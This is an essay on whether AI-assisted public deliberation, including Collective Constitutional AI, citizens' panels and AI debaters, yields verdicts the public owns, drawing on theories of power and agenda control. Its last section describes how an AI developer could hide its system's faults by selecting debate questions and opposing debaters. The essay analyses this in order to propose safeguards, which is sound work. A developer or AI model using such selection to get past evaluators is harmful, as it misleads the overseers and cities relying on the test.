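*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a language model. Anthropic already trained its models on a "constitution", a list of principles they use to judge their own answers, and wanted to find out what would happen if the public wrote one.

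The researchers chose the subject and wrote a set of opening statements. Participants submitted 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The average participant cast about 34 votes, equal to about 3% of the number of statements submitted, and software chose which statements each person saw. The researchers removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicated or technically infeasible. Most people would accept the first three reasons, but judging feasibility gives a company considerable discretion over its own product.

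They then scored the remaining statements by "group-aware consensus", which rewards support in every opinion group. If A people in a group agree with a statement and N people in the group vote on it, the group's score is (A + 1)/(N + 2). Multiplying the scores of all the groups gives the statement's final score:

score = Π (A + 1)/(N + 2)

Suppose 96 residents vote on two statements about a congestion charge, and the software divides them into groups of 78 and 18.

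| Statement | Agree in the larger group | Agree in the smaller group | Overall support | Score with two groups | Score with one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce a £5 charge | 71 | 3 | 77% | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Exempt night workers from any charge | 55 | 15 | 73% | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The charge has more supporters, but the exemption scores much higher because both groups like it. If the software had treated everyone as a single group, the charge would have come first. This scoring method protects minorities, but only those the software identifies as a group. It also excludes views that divide people. For example, participants in the chatbot exercise disagreed over whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, and the public constitution included neither view.

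The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two answers, which required judgment. For example, "The AI should be fair to everyone" could become an instruction to prefer the less biased answer or the one that gives each side equal space, and these will sometimes be different answers. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution.

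Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic decided how much of the public constitution to adopt. It kept its own constitution, but announced in 2024 that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

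### Letting citizens choose the topic

East Belgium, Belgium's small German-speaking community, has a permanent citizens' council that chooses topics for citizens' assemblies. Under a 2019 law, the council has 24 members, who serve for 18 months. It organises assemblies of 25 to 50 people selected by lot and follows up on their recommendations, which parliament must debate and answer. Political parties, the government and residents who collect 100 signatures can propose topics.

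The law is good evidence that politicians have given up some control over the agenda. There is less evidence that it changes what assemblies discuss. The council's first choice was care, the broad subject that Camden's officials later chose for their residents, so citizens and officials may often want to discuss the same things. Unlike Camden's residents, though, East Belgium's council could have chosen something else. Its 24 members still choose the topic for everyone else, topics have to fall within the community's powers, and parliament still makes the laws and controls the budget.

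Organisers can also collect questions from the public before a panel meets. Anyone could suggest a topic online for the G1000, a citizens' summit in Brussels in 2011. The organisers grouped the suggestions and put the most popular to a vote, and the summit discussed the three winners, which included social security and immigration. A council could do this without changing the law. But people who suggest topics online aren't a random sample, and the organisers decide which suggestions belong together. If they put "close roads to cars" and "charge drivers" under "traffic", they will have to decide later which one the panel discusses.

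AI makes it easier to collect and sort suggestions. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) cites a 2024 Finnish consultation on Polis with more than 18,000 participants. In Cambridge the same year, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse comments from a public consultation. But the way software groups comments can hide concerns that few people raise. Weinberg imagines a consultation on a transit plan in which 200 of 10,000 comments raise concerns about one immigrant neighbourhood, and a summary files them under "community impact" or drops them. He wants independent tests of whether AI summaries preserve unusual views as well as human-written summaries do, and would ban failing tools from public use.

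### Letting participants correct the summary

An obvious safeguard is to show people the summary while they can still change it. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, distinguish two ways of using AI to summarise a discussion. In one, the organisers give a transcript to a language model and present its summary to the group as "what you said". Practitioners compare this to plastic wrap between people and their own work. In the other, a facilitator checks the AI's first draft, and the group then revises it together. One of the paper's four authors co-founded Dembrane, a company that makes tools for public participation, so he has both experience of the subject and a commercial interest in it.

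The argument for revision is sensible, but it rests mainly on practitioners' experience. In the Habermas Machine experiments, critiques gave minority opinions more weight in the revised statements. Field trials would need to measure whether people notice errors in a summary, whether they speak up and whether the organisers then change the text. A group that starts from a draft may also correct its details without asking whether it addresses the right issue.

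Camden's second open consultation was poorly suited to checking the first. Respondents read a summary of the findings and said what the panel should consider next, but nobody asked them whether the summary was accurate. Only 26% of respondents, about 145 people, had taken part in the first consultation, and they made up roughly one in eight of its participants. Weinberg suggests showing participants how the system categorised their own contributions and letting them flag mistakes. Camden could have sent everyone who left an email address their original answer and the theme the team had put it under.

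The opengovernment.network page about the cabinet's decision on social care opens with an AI-generated summary of a different decision, made eight months earlier, to redevelop several blocks of housing. The page warns readers to check the full record, which is printed below the summary and is about social care. A participant would notice this mistake at once, but it is much harder to notice that a demand for a law has become a wish for guidance, especially for someone who wasn't in the room when the panel wrote the demand.

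The organisers keep a good deal of power even when participants can make corrections, because they decide how long people have, which corrections to accept and when the text is final. In Camden's last sessions, where members wrote and revised the expectations themselves, some groups ran out of time to refine the wording or settle disagreements. Camden Council admits this and calls the expectations a starting point for further work.

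### What another agenda would have produced

A public process usually happens once, so no one can observe what the same residents would have said about a different topic. Camden, for example, can't send its panel back to November 2025 and ask it to propose actions on affordability. Rejected drafts of the question rarely survive, and the people who write the final account often designed the process.

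The second Waves trial is in South Staffordshire, which differs from Camden in its residents, council and services as well as in any choices the organisers make. If its panel reaches different conclusions, nobody will be able to attribute them to the agenda. *Collective Constitutional AI* is unusual in including a comparison, but it compared the public's constitution with the company's. It doesn't show what the public would have written after different opening statements or under different rules for removing statements.

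A council could run two panels at once from the same pool, with different subjects or formats. Camden's final sessions took 12 hours, and it paid members the London Living Wage, a little under £15 an hour. Paying another 30 people would have cost about £5,000, though staff time would have added a lot more. Two panels are only two observations, however many members each has, because one persuasive person can influence a whole group. If in-house care remained in only one panel's results, the council would know that the result was fragile, but it would need several pairs of panels to show that the agenda was responsible.

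The summaries are much easier to test. Camden presumably still has the 2,235 priorities from its first consultation. It could remove any personal details and give the priorities to several teams, some of them using AI, without showing them the original ten themes. If most teams arrived at similar themes, the council could reasonably say the themes came from the residents. If one team found that "cost" covered half the answers and another divided those answers among four themes, the panel's ranking would depend partly on who had sorted them.

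There may be no public record of a public process using AI debate. Bertelsmann Stiftung lists nine uses of AI in its 50 cases from 22 countries, including translation, moderation and simulation, but not staging debates for citizens to judge. A council may still have tried it on a small scale.

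## Whether the verdict is the public's own

Camden's residents wrote a list of expectations, and the council decided which ones to adopt. In the congestion-charge example, 100 residents vote on the charge itself, but only on a question the council wrote. Whether the power to write the proposals or the power to vote on them would make a decision the public's own depends partly on what power is, which American political scientists have argued about since the 1950s.

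### What a tally leaves out

Two widely read books of that decade, by C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter, claimed that small elites ran the United States and its cities. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that neither writer had tested the claim against actual decisions. Lukes's *Power* (2005) lists what Dahl thought a proper test needed: a well-defined group, a fair sample of important decisions on which the group disagreed with others, and evidence that it regularly got its way. For *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl examined decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He recorded whose proposals passed, whose failed and who vetoed what. Different people prevailed in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

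If Dahl had studied the congestion-charge panel this way, he would have credited the council with a success, since it proposed the charge and the charge passed. Road closures wouldn't have appeared in his figures, because nobody formally proposed them, and the company that trained the debaters wouldn't have appeared either.

E. E. Schattschneider drew attention to such gaps in 1960. He wrote that "organization is the mobilization of bias", meaning that any way of organising politics brings some conflicts into the open and keeps others out. *Agenda Democracy* (Carpenter, 2023) describes one of Schattschneider's examples, the segregated American South, where the political system removed race relations from politics altogether.

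In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) used the term "nondecision-making" for limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values and political procedures. They later studied Baltimore, where the mayor and business leaders used appointments and task forces to stop black residents' demands from becoming a political threat. A council that leaves road closures off the ballot because shopkeepers would be furious has done something similar. At least some residents will know they wanted closures and couldn't vote on them.

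Lukes argued in the 1974 first edition of his book that power can also prevent people from having a grievance at all, by shaping what they want or making the existing order seem natural. If decades of transport planning have led residents to think that streets are for cars, perhaps nobody will ask for closures, and the council won't have to keep them off the ballot.

A debate is supposed to change people's minds, but Lukes is unsure whether doing so by rational persuasion counts as power. The persuader causes the change, yet the listener accepts the reasons for herself, and he sees no way to reconcile these two descriptions. Bachrach and Baratz offer a more practical distinction. Someone who influences you does so openly, whereas a manipulator disguises the nature and source of the demand, so that you don't realise anyone is demanding anything. By this distinction, a debater that openly argues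 for the charge is influencing the residents, but a company that tries out several versions of the debate and quietly uses the one that won the most votes for the charge is manipulating them, even if every sentence in it is true.

### Observing what didn't happen

Dahl's allies replied that nobody could study such things properly. Nelson Polsby pointed out that for every event, infinitely many others might have happened instead. A researcher has to decide which of these matter, and an outsider will probably choose the ones that suit his own politics. Raymond Wolfinger added that if people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and the researcher can't tell which.

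Lukes answered that power may be present even if it is hard to detect. He also pointed out that every claim about power, including Dahl's, depends on the counterfactual that B would have acted differently without A's action. Open conflict makes this easier to establish, because B has already shown what B wanted. Without open conflict, a researcher needs other evidence of what B would have done and how A prevented it.

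His main example was Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in two neighbouring Indiana cities that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson concluded that US Steel's reputation for power had kept the issue from being raised for years without the company having to do anything. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then take no position.

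This is a good answer to the claim that inaction can't be studied, but comparing two cities can't isolate the effect of one company. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked. Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. That makes coincidence less likely, though cities with powerful industries may differ in other ways.

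Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the idea of a nondecision confuses covert control with a general bias in the system. The complaint is fair, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to fix a slanted procedure. Bachrach and Baratz thought researchers could infer people's reasons from detailed observation, much as courts infer intent from behaviour. That may help identify covert control, but a general bias can exist without anyone intending it.

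AI debate makes some counterfactuals easy to observe. A council can run another debate with road closures on the ballot, whereas nobody could rerun the 1950s in Gary without US Steel. The council still has to decide which of countless alternatives to try. Polsby himself was willing to count outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted but didn't get, so the council could collect suggestions before the panel meets and test the popular ones. This would uncover suppressed demand for closures, but it wouldn't help if nobody had thought of them.

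The company's own panel can't settle whether the company has shaped what residents want. Lukes holds that people must identify their real interests themselves, by choosing with relative autonomy and independently of the power in question. A panel that hears only the company's debaters isn't choosing independently of the company, however satisfied its members are.

### Four tests of ownership

Dahl later made control of the agenda a criterion of democracy, alongside effective participation, equal votes, enlightened understanding and the inclusion of all adults subject to the laws. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he wrote that only the people should be able to decide how issues get onto the agenda. They may let others write the questions, as long as they can take that task back.

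An elected council can therefore argue that it already meets the criterion, since residents gave it control of the agenda and can remove it at the next election. But an election covers hundreds of issues at once, and few people will change their vote over the wording of one question. Carpenter expects agendas in democracies to be tightly controlled, and looks to petitions, protests and campaigns to open them up. Opponents of slavery, for example, petitioned legislatures to discuss a subject many assumed legislatures couldn't or shouldn't address.

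Control of the agenda is only one thing people might mean when they call a verdict the public's own. There are at least four possible tests:

- Robustness: the verdict would be the same under other reasonable designs.
- Control of the question: citizens can change the question or refuse to answer it.
- Contestability: citizens can inspect the rules afterwards and challenge them.
- Correctness: the verdict is right, whoever framed the question.

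Suppose the residents back the charge by 54 to 46. The verdict isn't robust if a different style of debate could move five votes, and the average effect in the detective experiment was larger than that. It also isn't robust if the residents would have chosen closures from a longer list. Most changes of style wouldn't reverse a vote of 80 to 20, but the residents might still have preferred closures.

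The robustness test depends on who decides which other designs are "reasonable". If the council decides, it can leave closures off the ballot and then out of the test as well. Letting opponents of the charge nominate some of the alternatives would help. Even so, a verdict can be robust because everyone takes the same thing for granted, as in Gary, where many differently designed panels might have ignored the smoke.

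The council could give the panel control of the question by setting aside the first session for amendments. Any panel member could propose one, and a majority could adopt it or send the question back unanswered. The panel would pass this test even if it changed nothing, because it could have added closures and chose not to. But the question would then belong to the 100 residents on the panel, and Dahl's criterion concerns the whole people. The rest of the city would need its own way to intervene, perhaps a petition like the one that lets residents of East Belgium propose topics to their citizens' council.

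Contestability requires much less of the residents in advance. The council could publish the wordings it rejected, the debaters' instructions and the anonymous ballots, and allow 60 days for objections. An independent reviewer could then order a new vote. Bachrach and Baratz explain why such a process matters even if hardly anyone uses it. In their account, people accept something as authoritative because they think someone could justify it with reasons that fit their own values. If nobody could, the authority is "false". A resident may accept a 60% threshold because she assumes there is a good reason for it, and an objection forces the council to give that reason.

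However, people can't object to what they don't notice. Publishing a trained model's instructions isn't enough, because its leanings may not appear in them. Objectors would need to be able to run the debaters themselves on their own questions.

Factual questions, such as how much a £5 charge would cut traffic, most clearly have correct answers. Whether the reduction is worth the money is a question of value, which may not have one. Some philosophers think moral questions have correct answers too, but a council can't settle a dispute over its charge by claiming to know the correct answer.

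Correctness is a good reason to rely on a verdict, particularly for someone who wants to train a model on it, but it doesn't make the verdict the public's, even on a factual question. A traffic engineer working alone might have given the same answer.

### When the tests disagree

The table shows four versions of the panel, each of which passes exactly one test.

| Version of the panel | Robust | Control of the question | Contestable | Correct |
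|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council fixes the question and keeps the rules secret, but the charge would win easily under every design its opponents suggest | Yes | No | No | No agreed answer |
| Residents write their own question and the charge wins by 51 to 49, but the organisers destroy the records | No | Yes | No | No agreed answer |
| The council fixes the question and the charge wins by 51 to 49, but the council publishes everything and allows appeals | No | No | Yes | No agreed answer |
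| The company secretly selects the most persuasive debate, and the panel correctly forecasts a 10% fall in traffic | No | No | No | Yes |

In the version with the landslide, the council can truthfully say that residents favour the charge. The robust result shows that the council didn't distort their verdict. But the residents were fortunate, because nothing would have stopped the council from asking a question that misrepresented them, and they would be no better protected next time.

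The residents who wrote their own question have a better claim to own the result, despite the narrow vote. Close votes are part of ordinary democracy. Burlington's voters would have elected a different mayor under other reasonable counting rules, but few people would say that the election therefore belonged to whoever chose the rule. So a result doesn't have to be robust to belong to the public. Robustness matters more when citizens had no control over the question, because it then shows how much their lack of control affected the result.

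A right to appeal alone is weaker than it looks. If residents can appeal against the threshold but not the pair of options, they may win a second vote on the same narrow question. An appeal can make up for residents' lack of control at the start only if the reviewer can add closures to the ballot.

For factual questions, it is reasonable to put correctness first and use challenges to find errors. A city shouldn't reject an accurate traffic forecast just because officials chose the question. For questions of value, the public has the strongest claim to own the verdict when it controls the question and has a real chance to challenge the rules. Most public decisions involve both kinds of question, and a designer can hide a value judgment inside a factual one. For example, asking whether a charge would cut traffic by 10% implies that 10% is the amount that matters.

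### Whether 100 people can speak for a city

All four tests concern how the panel reaches its verdict, but most of the city's residents never take part and may disagree with the result. Political theorists call a randomly selected group like this a mini-public, and they disagree about whether one should ever make a binding decision.

James Fishkin, who developed Deliberative Polling, gives the best-known defence of what mini-publics tell us. *Deliberation and Policy-Making* summarises his view that a good mini-public shows what the people would think if they had the time, resources and motivation to discuss an issue carefully. He thinks decision-makers should therefore take notice. But he also distinguishes a sample speaking for a nation from the nation speaking for itself.

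Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that giving mini-publics the power to decide would make a political system less democratic. Supporters of mini-publics claim that deliberation filters out ignorance and prejudice, and that random selection makes the group a mirror of the population. Lafont thinks neither claim can support the other.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 residents back the charge when they arrive and 54 when they leave. As a mirror, the panel suggests that most of the city opposes the charge, but as a filter, it suggests that people who think about the charge support it. If the council introduces the charge because the informed view is better, it must explain why it needs ordinary residents at all. It might get a still better view by adding foreign experts or by excluding people with something at stake, as courts do when they select juries. It's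 also hard to see why a city should hold elections if the informed judgment of a few always outranks the uninformed judgment of the many. If the council relies on the mirror instead, it has more reason to follow the residents' views on arrival, when most opposed the charge.

Fishkin can reply that the panel shows what the public would think if everyone had deliberated. That is a much stronger defence than either claim alone. But with 100 people, the margin of error due to random selection is about ten percentage points either way, so 54 votes wouldn't show that a majority of the whole city would back the charge after deliberating. The panel also hears one particular debate with particular debaters. The public might back the charge after that debate and oppose it after another, equally respectable one, in which case there is no single answer to what it would think. Fishkin's defence therefore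 holds only if other panels, hearing other respectable debates, would reach the same verdict.

*Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) objects to asking citizens to defer blindly to a panel's decision, as the rest of the city is asked to do here. People defer blindly, in this sense, if they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would make after reflecting on the relevant information. A nurse who knows nothing about traffic models can still reasonably defer to someone who shares her priorities, but she has no such reason to trust 54 strangers who may not care about people who drive home at 4 a.m.

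According to Lafont, Jane Mansbridge has suggested that deference isn't blind if citizens freely authorise a body and can withdraw their consent. Lafont replies that, by the same reasoning, a country ruled by a dictator would be a democracy if its people had appointed him and could later dismiss him. Her standard is stricter than Dahl's criterion, which allows people to delegate control of the agenda if they can take it back. A city would satisfy Dahl's criterion if it voted to let a company choose every question for its panels and could cancel the arrangement at any time. Lafont would still object if residents had no reason to expect the resulting decisions to reflect their values.

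She does accept an exception that Robert Goodin put to her. Under certain conditions, majority rule gives a person her way more often than any other rule would, so she has a reason to go along with majorities even when she loses. Control of the agenda can remove that reason. Suppose the nurse agrees with the majority on seven issues out of ten. If the council puts only the other three to a vote, she loses every vote.

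Lafont asks those with the power to decide to answer the objections of those who will have to obey, even objections they think are mistaken. She doesn't ask for unanimity, so a decision can meet her standard even though someone loses almost every vote, and she doesn't object to delegation as such. In science, it may be efficient to ignore a view that seems plainly wrong, but a city that makes the nurse pay £5 a night owes her a reason. The council could meet part of this obligation quite easily by publishing a reply to each main objection before it decides.

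Hélène Landemore is much more willing to give mini-publics power. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argues that choosing representatives by lottery is also democratic, since everyone has an equal chance to serve. She also wants citizens outside the assembly to be able to contribute ideas, put proposals on the agenda and force a referendum on laws they dislike. These rights partly answer Lafont's objection, because other citizens wouldn't simply have to accept the assembly's decisions.

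The lottery alone wouldn't give residents much influence. If a city of 200,000 people held four panels of 100 every year for 50 years, it would fill 20,000 places, enough for one resident in ten. The rest would have had the same chance of being selected but no say. Landemore's proposal therefore depends heavily on the rights to make proposals and to force a referendum. The congestion-charge panel has neither right, and its members didn't choose the topic. Her defence of mini-publics doesn't extend to a council that uses the prestige of random selection to support a process whose question it chose itself.

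The philosopher Philip Pettit says citizens exercise democratic control as authors when they elect the people who make policy, and as editors when they challenge particular decisions. A newspaper editor may write very little but can reject an article or demand changes. Pettit thinks citizens need to be editors too because elections alone would let a majority ignore everyone else's interests.

In Camden, residents wrote the expectations, but the cabinet could choose which to keep. The congestion-charge panel has less say over both the drafting and the selection, since it votes on a finished proposal. An appeals process would let residents change the proposal, as long as someone had to act on their objections. But if they can object only to what has been published, they can get the charge withdrawn and still never have a chance to choose closures.

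Pettit also proposed a test in *On the People's Terms* (2012). People who lose should be able to regard a decision as tough luck rather than the work of a will they don't control. A resident who lost by 46 to 54 on a question she helped to choose could see the result as tough luck. If she lost because the council had kept her preferred option off the ballot, she could blame the council.

### Every procedure has a designer

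A council might answer all these objections by pointing out that someone has to choose the question and the rules for any procedure. It might add that we accept the results of many such procedures, so the influence of designers can't make a result illegitimate.

The argument refutes the view that a verdict must be free of all influence. Dietrich's theorems on agendas support it by showing that no acceptable way of combining people's judgments makes the result fully independent of the agenda. Political theorists have also long accepted that the people who vote on proposals need not be the ones who write them. Carpenter notes that Harrington and Rousseau each imagined an ideal republic that worked this way.

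But the argument shows only that influence doesn't always make a verdict illegitimate. Somebody also has to draw the boundaries of electoral districts, and that doesn't excuse gerrymandering. Suppose 100 voters live in five districts of 20, and 60 of them support one party. A mapmaker can put 11 of the other party's 40 supporters in each of three districts and the remaining seven in the last two. The smaller party then wins three of the five districts. No map is neutral, but some are clearly fairer than this one.

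Letting citizens choose the question raises the same problem again, because they need rules for choosing it and someone has to write those rules. The problem could repeat forever, but in practice people usually start with rules they inherit and change them as they go. A panel could use the council's procedure for its first session, then vote on whether to keep it. The council would still influence the panel, but the panel could change the parts of the procedure it noticed and disliked. Every hour spent on rules would leave less time to discuss traffic.

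Separating the power to propose from the power to choose protects people only if the proposer has a reason to offer them something good. In Harrington's example, two girls share a cake fairly if one cuts and the other chooses, because the one who cuts gets the piece that is left. A council that offers residents a £9.90 charge or nothing lacks that incentive, because it isn't left with the worse option. The residents also can't choose a smaller charge.

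### Designers with something to gain

If influence is unavoidable, perhaps it matters who has it. A designer seems less dangerous if it has nothing to gain from the verdict, the city can replace it, and someone can hold it accountable.

Suppose the company that supplies the debaters also sells the cameras that would enforce the charge. Every design it proposes might be defensible, and a disinterested designer might have picked any of them. But the company can choose among them. Imagine that support for the charge averages 48% across all reasonable designs, with a standard deviation of four points and a roughly normal distribution. A designer who picks one at random gets a majority for the charge about 31% of the time. If the company can test k designs independently and use the most favourable, the probability is:

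1 − (1 − 0.31)ᵏ

With five designs, this is about 84%. The company hasn't lied or broken any rule, and a reviewer who examined only the chosen design would find nothing wrong with it. The calculation assumes that the company's tests predict the panel's vote perfectly. They wouldn't, but even rough tests would give the company an advantage.

The strongest reason to treat intended steering differently from unintended influence is that the company's choices consistently tip the result the same way, while a disinterested designer's choices may tip it in either direction. Requiring designers to register the question, the debaters and the rules before they run any tests would remove much of the company's advantage, as would choosing at random among several designs that both sides had approved.

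A verdict can fail to be the public's own even if nobody meant to steer it. Lukes argues that people and institutions can exercise power without meaning to. If a language model happens to write more fluently in favour of charges, the residents who lose because of it lose as much as if the company had planned it. Intention does affect whether the company deserves blame and which remedy is needed. Penalties may deter deliberate steering, but finding a slant that nobody knows about requires testing.

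One test of a supplier's influence is to replace its AI debaters with another company's and see whether the verdict changes. This test can miss influence that both suppliers have. Lukes describes two people who each do enough to change a third person's behaviour. Both exercise power, although either alone would have been enough. Similarly, two suppliers' models could learn the same slant from similar data and produce the same verdict. A city that swapped one for the other would wrongly conclude that the supplier didn't matter. It would learn more by switching to a supplier that worked in a very different way, or to human debaters.

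Residents elect the council, so they can hold it to account more easily than the company. The company answers to the council, which may be satisfied with a result that residents would object to. A contract could require the company to cooperate with an independent review whenever a set number of residents request one. Residents would then have a say over the company without waiting for an election.

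Interest, replaceability and accountability matter, but none of them is sufficient. A wholly disinterested expert could still choose a question that leaves out what residents care about most, and an accountable council could choose a popular but misleading one. These safeguards make abuse less likely, but they don't give citizens the power to ask a different question.

### When a developer designs its own test

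The conflict of interest is greatest when an AI developer designs the procedure that judges its own system. Suppose a company wants to sell an AI adviser to cities and has to show that the adviser doesn't mislead people. The company picks the test questions, has two copies of the adviser debate whether each answer is misleading, recruits the lay judges, and writes their instructions. This is convenient, and the company probably knows its system better than anyone, but it also gains from a favourable verdict.

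A company that chooses the debate questions can hide its system's faults even from good judges. Suppose 50 of 1,000 possible questions would expose a serious fault. If an outsider picks 100 questions at random, the chance of missing all 50 is less than 1%. A company that knows where its system is weak can leave out all 50. The judges might then be right in every debate and still be wrong to conclude that the system is reliable. Checking their accuracy on the chosen questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because it lies in how the questions were selected.

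The company's staff might also unintentionally choose questions similar to those they used in training, because those come to mind first, and so miss the same faults that training missed. Having an outside body choose the questions after the company has finished training would guard against both problems.

The debater that argues against the system is another weak point. A copy of the system may miss the same faults, and the developer's training may have made it less likely to raise certain criticisms. A rival company would have more reason to find faults, though its model might exaggerate them. Opposing interests can be useful if the judges know about them. But the two companies may also share an interest, and neither is likely to propose the question "Should the city use an AI adviser at all?", so residents should be able to add it.

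The question "Is this adviser safe enough to use?" mixes fact and value, which gives the developer extra discretion. The developer may have excellent evidence on how often the adviser misleads people, but it has no special authority on how many misleading answers a city should tolerate in return for faster service, because that is a question of value. If it tells the judges to approve the adviser when fewer than one answer in 1,000 is misleading, it has made that decision for them. Anthropic's researchers had similar discretion when they decided which of the public's proposed rules for its models were technically feasible.

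Independent evaluators can take over much of this work, but they need access to the system and often money. Bachrach and Baratz borrow the phrase "rule of anticipated reactions" for cases in which people adjust their demands to what they think others will accept. An evaluator who expects to lose access after asking an awkward question may not ask it. The developer needn't threaten anyone, just as US Steel didn't need to in Gary. A contract that guarantees access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator asks, would weaken that pressure. Payment from a public fund instead of the developer would weaken it further. The evaluator could also publish any questions that the developer declined to let it test.
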